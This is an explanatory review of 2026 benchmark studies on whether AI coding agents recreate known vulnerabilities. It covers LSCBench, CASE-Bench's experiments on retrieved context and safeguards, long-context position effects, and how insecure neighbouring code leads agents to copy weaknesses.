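The share of code that worked fell for every model as the tasks grew. From function to repository tasks, it fell by about five points for Claude Fable 5 and about 23 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

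From function to repository tasks, the secure pass rate rose for three of the six models and fell for the other three, although Wu and colleagues describe it as flat or rising for every model. Qwen3.8-Max's rate fell by only two tasks out of 150 and GLM-5.3's by four, which is close enough to flat. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's secure solutions fell by nearly a third, from 34 to 24. Nearly all of that drop is due to broken code, since the secure share of its working code barely changed.

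The secure share rose for the other five models. GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 had their lowest share on the file task, so security did not improve steadily as the tasks grew. With one attempt at each of 150 tasks, chance alone moves a rate near 20% by about three points either way. Many of the differences in the table are not much bigger. The largest is GPT-5.6-Sol's rise from 20.0% to 30.7%.

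LSCBench's tasks can also be matched one by one, which is needed to find a loss of security hidden by a stable share of secure code. Wu and colleagues recalculated each model's results using only the vulnerabilities for which its code worked every time, which left between 75 and 124 per model. On these, GPT-5.6-Sol's code was secure in 20.5% of function tasks and 33.3% of repository tasks. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi-K3 each gained about five percentage points, and the other three models changed by less than three. Across all six models, the rates were 23% for function tasks, 23% for file tasks and 28% for repository tasks, practically the same as before the recalculation. More than half of the rise came from GPT-5.6-Sol.

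A stricter comparison uses only the 52 vulnerabilities for which all six models wrote working code at every size. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of secure code nearly doubled, from 23.1% to 42.3%, while GLM-5.3's fell from 28.8% to 21.2%. GLM-5.3's fall is a difference of only four tasks, so it is weak evidence that larger tasks make its code less secure.

*PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which has no security tests, found a much steeper fall in working code. It took functions, files and whole repositories from the same 58 projects. The best methods got 71.7% of the functions, 76.7% of the files and 31.0% of the repositories right. These methods used older models, such as GPT-5.4, and different tools at different sizes, so the small difference between functions and files means little. The drop for repositories, though, is too big to dismiss. Rebuilt repositories that compiled usually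 passed most of their tests, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles were build settings, dependencies and matching interfaces. LSCBench leaves the build scripts and dependencies in place, which is probably one reason its agents still completed 80% of the repository tasks.

### Does old code invite the old vulnerability?

Wu and colleagues suggest that security holds up in the larger tasks because an agent building a module from a description decides for itself how data will flow and where to check it. When an agent fills a gap in existing code, they think it is more likely to follow the surrounding structure and recreate the vulnerable design.

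One example is a function task from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The agent had to write a nine-line definition of some settings, one of which was the password for a signing key. Short labels in the definition determine whether each setting appears when syft prints its configuration. GLM-5.3 read similar definitions nearby, found that their labels made every setting visible, and wrote its own labels the same way. As a result, the password appeared in syft's debugging output and in the component lists that its users publish. All six models wrote the same labels. The official fix changes two labels so that neither the key nor the password is printed.

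But the idea has problems as an explanation of the whole pattern. The gaps in a function task cover every line that the fix changed, so the code around them is essentially the same before and after the fix. An agent cannot be copying the vulnerable lines from that code, although it can copy habits, as in syft. The low scores on file tasks are also hard to reconcile with the idea. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents do badly there because they have neither the original function's structure to follow nor the freedom to design the module. This implies that the old structure helps agents, which conflicts with the explanation for the repository tasks, where it misleads them.

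The specifications could produce the same pattern. The function specification is the most detailed, and the drafting agent based it on the vulnerable code. It can therefore closely follow the steps of that code, even when each sentence is also true of the fixed code. In a function task from LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own server, the missing function fetches the content at a given address. For an address on the local disk, the specified steps are to strip a prefix, follow any symbolic links (files that point to other files) and read the result. All six models wrote code that would read files anywhere on the disk, including the system's list of user accounts. The fixed code follows the links, then checks that the file is inside the folder where models are kept before reading it. A less detailed specification might not have led the agents through the vulnerable code's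 steps so closely.

Memorization is another possible explanation. In a function task from libheif, an image library, GPT-5.6-Sol took the first item of a list without checking whether the list was empty, as the original vulnerable code had. The original code was no longer in the repository, so the model probably reproduced it from its training data. The other five models included a check. The experts examined 20 failed attempts per model and found that GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced published code from memory, and that Claude Fable 5 did so word for word more than any other model. Models may be more likely to reproduce memorized code when they fill a gap in a familiar file than when they write a module from a new description.

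These explanations lead to different predictions. If the surrounding code is responsible, rewriting it to suit a safer design should raise the secure pass rate even when the gap and the specification stay the same. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tests part of this by varying how secure the surrounding code is. If the specification is responsible, agents should do better on function tasks when they get a less detailed description. If memorization is responsible, the difference between function and repository tasks should be smaller in the 35 Java applications, whose code the models are less likely to have seen in training.

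### More work without more security

Coding agents that took more turns (steps of work) did not generally write more secure code, even though an agent can use extra turns to read the repository or test its code. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns and had the highest secure pass rate. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many turns and had lower secure pass rates. Better models may simply be quicker, but comparing solutions by the same model gives mostly the same result. At a given task size, secure solutions took about as many turns as working but exploitable ones, except that Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 spent markedly more turns on their secure repository solutions.

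In one file task, Kimi-K3 tested its code extensively, but none of its 33 final checks used a malicious file. The task was to write a service that imports settings from an archive of files in YAML, a common text format. The agent read 11 other files and found a way to compile the project when the usual build command failed. Its own tests revealed that a corrupt archive would look like a successful import, and it fixed the problem. All 33 final checks passed, as did the benchmark's 14 functional tests. However, the agent had used the YAML library's default reader, which creates whatever type of object a file specifies. The security tests uploaded files that exploited this to write to the server's disk and contact another machine, and every attack succeeded. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's restricted reader and passed.

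### Rules that the task never states

The type of weakness mattered far more than the size of the task. Across all models and task sizes, the secure pass rate was 34.3% for memory safety, where the defence is often a bounds check or a test for an empty value. It was about 24% for injection and for path and file handling, and 18.3% for access control. The rate was lowest for two types whose defence depends on a rule that the specification doesn't give. Only 3 of 126 attempts prevented server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address that it should refuse. Only 1 of 144 attempts prevented information exposure, as in the syft example.

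Wu and colleagues conclude that the agents write secure code as a side effect of writing good code, and seldom account for how someone might attack the finished program. Good coding practice covers handling an empty list but not enforcing a rule about which folder a server may read from. Server-side request forgery and information exposure remained near the bottom even with the one-sentence security reminder.

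For 57 of the 150 vulnerabilities in LSCBench, no model wrote secure code at any task size, so the benchmark can't be used to tell whether larger tasks make those vulnerabilities harder to avoid. Across the other 93, the pooled secure pass rates were 35% for function tasks, 31% for file tasks and 37% for repository tasks, so the overall averages did not hide a large drop. Vulnerabilities that depend on unstated rules might still become harder to avoid in larger tasks, but today's agents fail them too often for such an effect to be detected.

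### Securing a vulnerability once and securing it again

Claude Fable 5 secured 57 vulnerabilities in at least one size of task, but only 18 in all three sizes. Kimi-K3 secured 47 in at least one size and 3 in all three. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that success at one size is no evidence that a model has fully understood a vulnerability.

A secure function makes it more likely that the same agent will also write a secure file or module, but it is far from a guarantee. Of the 33 vulnerabilities that Claude Fable 5 secured as function tasks, it secured 18 at both of the other sizes. For the six models together, the figure is 66 out of 195, or about a third. If Claude Fable 5's successes at the three sizes had been unrelated, it would have secured only about two vulnerabilities at all three.

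The inconsistency may also come from variation between runs rather than from task size. An agent given the same task twice may write a list of arguments the first time and a shell command the second. Wu and colleagues ran each task once, so their results can't separate this variation from the effect of size. Repeating the function tasks a few times would show how much of the inconsistency occurs even when the task stays the same.

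### More to write and less to read

Dependence on existing code may decrease as LSCBench's tasks grow from function to file to repository. In the function task, nearly all of the existing program stays in place, and half of the repositories have more than about 70,000 lines. The new function has to fit the callers, data types and conventions already there. In the 68 cases where the repository task removes all the source code, hardly any of the old program is left for the new code to fit. The higher secure share in repository tasks could therefore be evidence that depending on existing code makes generated code less secure. This evidence is weak because the specification changes along with the task, and because file tasks did no better than function tasks even though they leave less of the old code in place.

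Yu and colleagues, who keep the gap fixed and vary the code shown, leave larger edits that span several files to future work.

The coarser specification may also let an agent avoid a vulnerability by accident. An agent that rebuilds a whole module may leave out a rarely used feature, and if the vulnerability was in that feature, the attack will fail. Wu and colleagues made this harder by sending the attacks and the ordinary requests through the same entry points, so that blocking an entry point also breaks functional tests. But with about 11 functional tests per vulnerability, an agent could probably leave a minor feature out of a module of several thousand lines without failing any of them.

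A bigger limitation is that the security tests don't grow with the task. They attack the same known vulnerability whether the agent has written 155 lines or 4,120, although the longer program has many more places for a new one. The secure share was lowest on the largest web backends of von Arx and colleagues, where the attacks covered more types of weakness. Both results can be right, because an agent may be no more likely to recreate a particular vulnerability in a larger task and still leave more vulnerabilities in the finished code. Counting those would require new attacks on the rest of the agent's code or a careful review by hand.

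## What happens when the model is shown more of the repository

Models that are given more of a repository before completing the same short piece of missing code produce working code slightly more often, but most of that code is still exploitable. The main evidence comes from Yu and colleagues' CASE-Bench, which varies only the code supplied with the request. The secure pass rate barely changed when that code was selected by ordinary methods or when the prompt included 118,000 tokens of the repository. It nearly doubled with a short prompt containing the checks and rules that each task needed.

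### One GIF reader, five prompts

The image library libjpeg-turbo has separate readers for several file formats. Its GIF reader once divided by zero when a file's width was set to zero (CVE-2021-20205), although the readers for other formats rejected such files. In the CASE-Bench task based on this bug, the model has to write the lines that read the image's dimensions, without being told that a dimension may be zero.

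Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 this task with repository code chosen in five ways. Four selections contained no check for a zero dimension. In every run with those four, the model's code passed the functional tests but failed on a GIF of zero width. The fifth happened to include the reader for Targa files, which has the check. GPT-5.4 reproduced the check, and its code was secure in every run.

The model, the request and the tests were the same each time, so the difference came from the supplied code. One well-chosen example can't show how often this happens. The full benchmark repeats the comparison on 145 tasks in seven programming languages, drawn from 144 CVEs in 51 open-source projects.

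### Building and checking the tasks

Ten security experts built the benchmark from 1,236 vulnerability records. They dropped fixes that changed more than ten files and tried to rebuild 236 of the remaining cases. They lost 41 of these because the old code no longer compiled, and another 30 because they could not reproduce the attacks.

In CASE-Bench, the model fills a gap with a median length of ten lines, far shorter than the gaps in LSCBench's function tasks. It always sees the rest of the file, so even "the file alone", the baseline for every comparison, gives it more code than the snippet benchmarks do.

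CASE-Bench sorts outputs into four groups. An output is unbuildable if the model's patch does not apply or the project fails to build or start, and incorrect if the project runs but fails a functional test. Working outputs are either exploitable or secure.

As in A.S.E, the model must return its code as a patch, so some outputs may fail to build because of trouble with the format. The attack counts as successful only if it has a visible effect, such as a report from a memory checker or an action the user wasn't authorized to take.

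The tests gave the correct result for both the vulnerable and the fixed version of the project in all 145 tasks. Repeated runs gave the same results after the team repaired the start-up scripts of three tasks. In a manual audit, human judgements matched the automatic ones 95.7% of the time.

For each task, two experts also judged where a reader could learn which protection was needed. The request and the file being edited are enough for 38 tasks, while 99 require code from elsewhere in the repository. That is about two thirds of the benchmark, although a model may still add the right protection by default without seeing that code.

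### Ways to choose what the model reads

The median project has 86,000 lines of code, or about 1.1 million tokens. Only 6% of the projects would fit into a prompt of 128,000 tokens, so some method has to select which code the model sees. Yu and colleagues compared eleven such methods from published research and widely used tools, all designed to help a model write code that works.

Two of the methods show the model code close to the gap it has to fill. One repeats the surrounding lines just before the point where the model starts writing, and the other supplies a longer stretch of the file and the declarations that the file imports.

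Three methods look for similar code elsewhere in the repository. The simplest, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the code before the gap, giving rare words more weight. ReACC-Hybrid, the method that found the Targa check, also compares numerical representations of the passages, so it can match code that does a similar job with different words. The third has a language model write the search queries and learns which kind of search to use.

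Another three methods follow the structure of the program, collecting the definitions that the file imports, the other code it depends on, or related files and parent classes. One method retrieves repeatedly. The model writes a draft, the software searches for code similar to it, and the model writes again with the results in its prompt. In the remaining two, software agents select passages using either SWE-agent's search tools or Claude Code's tools for reading and searching files. A model without tools then writes the code from those passages.

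Each method could add at most 8,000 tokens. The experiment also included a large context of up to about 118,000 tokens, filled first with code from the edited file's directory and then with code from directories farther away. A third, reference context averaged 2,700 tokens and contained only the code that the experts had marked by hand as relevant to security: the path from the untrusted input to the dangerous operation, and the safeguards. A safeguard is code elsewhere in the repository that enforces or defines the needed protection, such as a validator or a permission rule.

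Six models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, attempted every task three times under 19 conditions, which makes 49,590 outputs.

### More working code, about as insecure as before

Each row below pools 2,610 outputs from all six models. The secure shares are calculated from the published pass rates.

| Code added to the file | Mean tokens added | Functional pass rate (%) | Secure pass rate (%) | Working but exploitable (%) | Secure share of working code (%) |
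|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.9 | 12.6 | 44.3 | 22 |
| Lines around the gap, repeated | 3,100 | 57.4 | 12.8 | 44.6 | 22 |
| More of the file, with imports | 6,800 | 57.8 | 13.2 | 44.6 | 23 |
| Similar code, by shared words (BM25) | 7,900 | 60.3 | 11.5 | 48.8 | 19 |
| Similar code, two kinds of matching (ReACC-Hybrid) | 7,800 | 61.9 | 15.4 | 46.5 | 25 |
| Similar code, choice of searches | 7,700 | 65.1 | 14.9 | 50.2 | 23 |
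| Imported definitions | 5,200 | 52.1 | 11.8 | 40.3 | 23 |
| Dependencies of the file | 6,100 | 56.4 | 13.3 | 43.1 | 24 |
| Related files and parent classes | 6,400 | 54.6 | 12.3 | 42.3 | 23 |
| Repeated retrieval with a draft | 7,900 | 55.0 | 12.9 | 42.1 | 23 |
| Chosen with SWE-agent's tools | 6,900 | 55.0 | 11.7 | 43.3 | 21 |
| Chosen by Claude Code | 7,200 | 63.8 | 16.3 | 47.5 | 26 |
| Large context | 118,000 | 60.9 | 12.1 | 48.8 | 20 |
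| Reference context | 2,700 | 62.3 | 24.8 | 37.5 | 40 |

The eleven methods changed the functional pass rate by -4.8 to +8.2 points and the secure pass rate by -1.1 to +3.7 points. None of the changes in the secure pass rate was statistically significant. On average, 58.1% of outputs worked and 13.3% were also secure, both within about a point of the results for the file alone.

The retrieval method that produced the most working code did not produce the most secure code. Rankings of the methods by how often their code worked and by how often it was secure agreed only moderately, so a team that picks a method by how often its code works may miss a safer one.

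Adding code can also make a model fail more often. The method that supplies imported definitions lowered the functional pass rate to 52.1%. It also had the lowest rate of working but exploitable code in the table, apart from the reference context, because less of its code worked. Of the code that did work, 23% was secure, practically the same share as with the file alone.

### Why exploitable code can increase on its own

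Every working output is either secure or exploitable, so the two groups have to add up:

change in functional pass rate = change in secure pass rate + change in working but exploitable code

For the method with a choice of searches, working code rose by 8.2 points, of which 2.3 were secure and 5.9 were exploitable. Nearly three quarters of the additional working code was therefore exploitable, slightly less than the 78% of working code that was exploitable with the file alone. At that 78% rate, the increase would have been 1.8 points of secure code and 6.4 points of exploitable code. These figures therefore don't show that the added context made the model's working code less secure.

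A likely reason is that retrieved code mostly supplies the names, types and calling conventions that a program needs to compile and give the right results, so it turns failing programs into working ones. In the GIF task, knowing how the project stores an image's dimensions would help a model write a working reader, but would not help it recognize that a width of zero is dangerous. The functional tests don't require a check for zero width, so the additional working programs can be just as insecure as the earlier ones.

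Compared with the file alone, the large context produced about 104 more working outputs out of 2,610. About 13 fewer outputs were both working and secure, so about 117 more worked but were exploitable. The secure share of working outputs fell from 22% to 20%. A drop of 13 secure outputs is too small to show that the extra code did harm. It is also a net figure, so some tasks may have gained secure outputs while others lost them.

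Security could still have changed even though the secure share stayed nearly constant, because the added code also changed which tasks had working solutions. Ruling that out would take a matched comparison like the one in LSCBench.

Different tasks benefited from different kinds of code. Yu and colleagues used two runs to pick the best of the eleven methods for each task and model, then scored the third run. The functional pass rate rose to 70.8% and the secure pass rate to 19.6%, but 72% of the working code was still exploitable. No real tool could choose methods this way, because it would need to know which earlier outputs had been secure.

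### A small amount of the right code

The reference context raised the secure pass rate from 12.6% to 24.8% with 2,700 tokens, about 1/44 the size of the large context. It beat the best of the eleven methods by 8.5 points, a statistically significant difference. It also had the lowest rate of working but exploitable code, 37.5%, even though more of the code worked than with the file alone. Together, these last two results are the clearest sign of better security in the experiment.

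Security-themed code from an unrelated project raised the secure pass rate by only 0.3 points, so the models did not just react to seeing security code. A general security instruction raised the rate by 1.3 points, a surprisingly small gain compared with LSCBench, where a single sentence added 16 points or more for three of four models. The LSCBench models were newer. They also worked as agents that could look up a project's rules, and a reminder is more useful to a model that can find the rule it is supposed to follow.

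The reference context is a diagnostic tool, since experts who knew the vulnerability selected its contents. The same six models could write much more secure code when given the relevant few thousand tokens. Removing individual safeguards from the context lowered the secure pass rate, so the content of those safeguards accounts for at least part of the gain.

The failure of the large context is harder to explain, because it contained much of the useful code. On average, it included 63% of the definitions that the historical fix refers to, compared with 12% for the file alone and at most 47% for the eleven methods. These percentages are only a rough guide to security, since a fix also refers to ordinary functions, but they make it unlikely that the large context failed because it contained nothing relevant.

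*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that better retrieval may not improve ordinary coding results either. It describes a benchmark that includes repositories as large as Chromium's, with about 35 million lines, and a retrieval tool that became much better at putting relevant code in front of the agent.

### How much code to add

In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues varied the limit on added code from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, using three of the six models. With the file alone, these three had a secure pass rate of 13.5%. When ReACC-Hybrid selected the added code, the rate rose to 16.6% at 8,000 tokens and fell to 14.6% at 32,000. Repeated retrieval and the method that follows the file's dependencies both did best at 4,000 tokens. With the large context, the rate stayed about the same as with the file alone.

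The rise and fall fits the way search works, since the best matches come first and a larger limit admits passages ranked as less relevant. As the limit rose from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, ReACC-Hybrid continued to find more of the definitions used in the fix, but security-related code shrank from 19% to 6% of what it supplied. Some repositories also had insecure examples, meaning existing code with the same weakness the model should avoid. On tasks from those repositories, the share of prompts containing such an example rose from 41% to 90%.

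The amount of code and its content changed together, so the experiment can't show whether the decline came from the added length or from bad examples. The decline is also uncertain, because it amounts to only two percentage points, or about 26 of 1,305 outputs, and the researchers treated the analysis as exploratory. They had not predicted that 8,000 tokens would work best, and a rerun could easily put the peak somewhere else. The more reliable finding is that quadrupling the retrieved code brought no further gain.

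### Code buried in the middle

A model may also overlook a safeguard that is in its prompt. To test this, Yu and colleagues varied the safeguard's position in contexts of different lengths. Putting it in the middle lowered the secure pass rate by 0.6 points when the context had 4,000 tokens and by 5.9 points when it had 64,000. The larger drop is about half the improvement that the reference context gave over the file alone in the main experiment.

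A longer context seems to do little damage when the safeguard is not buried. Appending up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code raised the rate of working but exploitable code by at most 0.9 points. The two results are compatible, because appended code leaves the safeguard near the beginning, but they use different measures and lengths, so the comparison is rough.

Researchers outside security have studied the same problem with questions that have a single right answer. In a typical test, a model reads many documents, only one of which contains the answer, and does worse when that document is in the middle. GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points this way, but *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect in recent models. With 20 documents in English, moving the one containing the answer changed accuracy by at most 2.1 points for GPT-5.2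 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, even with extended reasoning switched off. Those contexts are short compared with a repository, though, and CASE-Bench's penalty was also tiny in short contexts.

### Finding the text and using it

Even a model that finds the relevant text may fail to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the facts and the question in short problems that models could already solve. They separately asked the model to recite the original problem word for word, to check that it could still find everything. With inputs extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

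The filler in that test was a collection of essays, which might have distracted the model. Du and colleagues therefore replaced it with blank space, and then prevented the model from attending to the filler at all. The model could then use only the facts and the question, and only the distance between them had changed. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Llama's score still fell from 57.3% to 7.3% with 30,000 hidden tokens. The researchers connect such losses to training, which may cover some positions in a long text much less than others.

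Stronger models lost far less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's score on HumanEval fell by 3.1 points and Gemini 2.0's by 1.8. The tasks measured correctness on small functions, and none tested security. The results make it plausible that a long prompt could weaken a model's use of a safeguard, but CASE-Bench has trouble detecting effects of about this size.

The content of the rest of the prompt may matter more than its length. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When that text consisted of similar problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. With news and encyclopedia articles instead, it did just as well in the middle as at the end.

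Across the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. Three of four newer models were almost unaffected when the surrounding problems included worked solutions. But when those problems had no solutions, all four models lost between 16 and 56 points on problems in the middle. Part of this loss may have occurred because it was unclear which of the many unanswered questions the model should answer. A clearly marked gap in a file wouldn't create that ambiguity.

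Repositories contain a lot of text that resembles the task. The GIF reader is stored with readers for other formats, and a web page that edits a record is usually stored with pages that edit other records. Blank space and unrelated essays are therefore poor substitutes for repository code. A similar passage may contain the right check, as the Targa reader did, or lack it, so resemblance alone is a poor predictor of whether a passage will help or harm.

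### Newer models and longer prompts

The strongest models of late 2026 are much better at finding text in long prompts than the models in most of these experiments. In MRCR v2, a common test of this ability, a long conversation contains several identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the response to a particular one (*Distractor-Aware Truncation*, 2026). Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra güvenlik testinde yüzde 100 yaptı, OpenAI yeni bir eşiği aştı*, reports OpenAI's results for the version with eight identical requests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on conversations of up to a million tokens. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8% at the same lengths.

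A model this good at retrieval might lose less than 5.9 points when a safeguard is in the middle of its prompt. But MRCR prompts specify exactly what to look for, while CASE-Bench requests never mention security. To use a permission rule that is 60,000 tokens away, a model first has to recognize that the operation may need a permission, and even a perfect MRCR score isn't evidence that it will.

Many models still lose accuracy on longer inputs when a test requires more than finding a passage. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents. When the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median loss of accuracy was 10.4 points, and only one model lost none. Many models also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents never mention.

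Keeping prompts as short as possible has its own risks, even though these results could suggest doing so. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) studied agents that carry out long chains of dependent steps. The agents succeeded less often as the number of steps grew, and their success fell faster when the context was cut down. Adding extra text lowered performance overall but left the rate of decline about the same. Cutting context without checking what it contains can remove something the model needs later, and a safeguard is easy to cut because code can work without it.

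### What "no significant difference" leaves open

For the models and tasks in CASE-Bench, more code chosen by ordinary methods did not clearly help or harm security on average, though individual tasks such as the GIF reader went from never secure to always secure. A power calculation on a pilot run indicated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.6 percentage points. The secure pass rate with the file alone was 12.6%, so a method could have raised it by nearly half, to 18%, without the study reliably detecting the gain. The study could also have missed a harmful effect of the same size. The comparisons tested for significance did not include the large context.

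Six projects supply 67 of the 145 tasks, and tasks from one project often share coding habits and safeguards, so there are fewer than 145 independent cases. Yu and colleagues therefore treated the project as the unit in their statistics. The resulting uncertainty is wide, with a 95% interval for the file alone of 9.3% to 16.2%. Leaving out the six projects changed the effect sizes slightly and largely preserved the ranking of the methods.

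To compare the methods fairly, the researchers rebuilt each one in a common pipeline, keeping its rules for ranking code and replacing the parts that depended on a particular programming language. Some methods therefore ran on languages that their designers had never tested. A poor result, such as the 4.8-point drop in working code for imported definitions, may partly reflect the rebuilding. The 8,000-token limit appears to matter less, because the order of the methods barely changed when each could use its original limit.

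Memorized fixes could also hide an effect of context, since a model can reproduce them without being shown the safeguard. The median CVE in the benchmark dates from 2020, and only 19 tasks come from 2024 or later. When the researchers altered the code of 40 tasks without changing what it did, the secure pass rate moved by at most 1.6 points. They also excluded outputs that closely matched the old or the fixed code, and this did not change the ranking of the methods. So memorization is unlikely to explain the main result, although the researchers do not rule it out.

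## The safeguards and insecure examples in the added code

The code supplied with a request affects security mainly through the checks and rules it contains, or through examples that lack them. In CASE-Bench's GIF reader task, GPT-5.4 wrote secure code with only one of five contexts, the one that included another reader's check for a zero dimension. The search that produced this context selected code for its similarity to the GIF reader, so it found the check by luck. In a project where the most similar reader lacked that check, the search would have supplied an insecure example.

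To measure both effects, Yu and colleagues edited contexts one element at a time and reran three of their six models.

### Taking a safeguard out and putting one in

Yu and colleagues started with the reference context, the short selection of code that experts had marked as relevant to each task's security. They removed one kind of safeguard at a time and left everything else in place.

| Safeguard removed | Change in secure pass rate (points) |
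|---|---|
| Safe function that the project provides for the operation | -8.1 |
| Validator, which checks a value before use | -6.7 |
| Policy, such as a rule about who may edit a record | -5.2 |
| Caller contract, which states what calling code must guarantee | -3.9 |

PJSIP's rule that every buffer must end in a zero byte is an example of a caller contract. Each row covers only the tasks that had that safeguard, so the order of the rows is less certain than the losses. On access-control tasks, removing only the policy led to a loss of 11.3 points.

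Removing code also shortens the context and shifts the position of what remains. To control for this, Yu and colleagues filled each gap with irrelevant code of the same length. The secure pass rate still fell by 3.6 to 7.7 points, so nearly all of the loss came from the missing content.

However, part of the loss has little to do with security. Between 56% and 62% of the lost secure outputs still worked but were now exploitable, and the rest no longer worked. A project's safe function for opening a file also shows a model how the project opens files, so without it some of the code fails.

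Conversely, when Yu and colleagues added the missing safeguards to the context chosen by the best ordinary method, the secure pass rate rose by 5.9 points.

Giving safeguards neutral names throughout the repository lowered the secure pass rate by 3.1 points, even though the code still did the same thing. The loss was 4.6 points on web tasks and 1.2 on memory-safety tasks. A model can infer what a function is for from a name such as `check_permission`, but it can recognize a comparison between a length and a limit without a name. A project with obscure names for its permission checks may therefore get less secure code from the same model.

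### One insecure example

For 74 of the 145 tasks, the repository contained an insecure example. Yu and colleagues inserted one at a random position in the reference context. The rate of working but exploitable code rose by 6.3 points, even though the context still included the safeguard. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same position raised the rate by only 0.6 points. In the context chosen by the best ordinary method, an insecure example raised it by 4.8 points.

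The control rules out length and position as the main cause, but an insecure example may also lead to more exploitable programs by showing the model how to complete the task. Some of the additional exploitable programs may not have worked at all without the example. Turning a broken program into a working, exploitable one is a different kind of harm from making a secure program exploitable.

The insertion result also helps explain why the secure pass rate fell when the limit on retrieved code rose from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The decline was small and may not be real. If it is, the insecure examples that came with the larger limit are a more likely cause than the added length, because irrelevant code did almost no harm.

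### The same gap in a safer and a less safe repository

Yu and colleagues gave the model the example directly. A coding agent has to come across an example in the codebase, and may have many similar functions to choose from. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, a 2026 study by Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich, measures how the security of that similar code affects the security of what agents write.

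One task comes from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The agent had to complete a function that builds the path of a new file on one type of card, then tries one file number after another until it finds a free one. The code for another type of card, MyEID, has nearly the same function. In the secure version of the repository, the MyEID function first checks that the path has room for two more bytes, a check that the insecure version lacks. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the MyEID function in both versions and copied its logic into the unfinished function. The program with the copied check resisted the attack, and the one without it crashed.

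To find such cases, Sun and colleagues started from 1,507 vulnerabilities in CyberGym, a collection of reproducible memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects. In 804 of them, the fix changed a single function. Software then found that 253 of those 804 had similar code elsewhere in the repository. The researchers reviewed about 50 of the 253 by hand and kept 20, from five projects including FFmpeg and Ghostscript.

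For each task, the researchers made a secure and an insecure version of the repository. If most of the similar code was insecure, they kept the original repository as the insecure version and rewrote the insecure passages to make the secure one. If most of it was secure, they did the opposite. Both versions had the same gap and the same task description, which did not mention the vulnerability. The researchers also confirmed that their edits had neither fixed the target bug nor opened another route to it. In both versions, the attack worked against the old code and failed against the official fix.

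The experiment covered five models released between July and September 2026. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 ran in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex. Each model attempted every task five times in each version, giving 100 outputs per model per version.

All five models wrote less secure code in the insecure version. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of successful outputs was 91% in the secure version and 42% in the insecure one, a gap of 49 points. The smallest gap was 25 points, and the average was 35.4. These are big effects, given that the task was the same in both versions. Twenty tasks are too few to rank the models, but five gaps of this size in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

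The success rate here is a more lenient measure than the secure pass rate in the other benchmarks. An output succeeds if the project builds and the known attack does not crash it. No functional tests check what the new code does, so a function that does the wrong job could count as secure. This probably raises the rates in both versions, but there is no obvious reason why it would raise the secure version's rate by 35 points more.

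### Neighbours that the task doesn't need

The C and C++ comparison has no neutral version, because an agent can't complete a function in FFmpeg without the surrounding code. The gap therefore combines the harm from insecure code with the help from secure code. To separate these effects, Sun and colleagues ran a second experiment with web backends, which an agent can write from scratch.

The study used 24 of the backend scenarios that von Arx and colleagues had generated, each in four frameworks, for 96 tasks. The agent wrote its application either in an empty project or beside up to five finished applications. The finished applications were unrelated to the new one, but some of the same types of weakness could occur in them. Each had a secure and an insecure version, and both passed all their functional tests.

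| Agent | Change with insecure neighbours (points) | Change with secure neighbours (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | -4.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | -3.5 | +9.0 |
| Average, including Claude Opus 5 | -3.4 | +4.4 |

These figures are changes in the secure pass rate relative to the empty project, with full functional tests. Claude Opus 5 lost the least beside insecure neighbours, 2.1 points. With 288 programs per condition, chance can move a rate by two or three points, so no single loss is convincing. The consistency across agents is stronger evidence, since every agent did worse beside insecure neighbours and better beside secure ones. In a further run with instructions to follow the existing style, both effects were larger with five neighbours than with one.

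The average difference between secure and insecure neighbouring code was 7.8 points, less than a quarter of the difference in the C and C++ repositories. Sun and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to the fact that an agent writing a separate application can ignore the code around it, while one filling a gap in an existing program has to read it. The C and C++ tasks also come only from places with closely similar code nearby, which makes copying easy.

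Insecure neighbours did little harm when their weaknesses could not occur in the new application. The changes were small and went in both directions, even when the researchers told the agents to follow the existing style. In another test, the researchers gave every neighbour the same type of weakness. The agents then wrote more vulnerabilities of that type, especially when it was poorly protected credentials, path traversal or cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser). Other types hardly changed. So the agents reused specific insecure methods from the existing code and did not become careless in general.

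### Telling the agent to be careful

Sun and colleagues tried three additions to the request. The first was an instruction to explore the repository and follow its structure and style, which is common advice in real projects. With it, the gaps in the C and C++ tasks widened to between 39 and 55 points. The second was a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, and the third was a general reminder to follow good security practice. These two narrowed the gap for every agent, to between 11 and 32 points.

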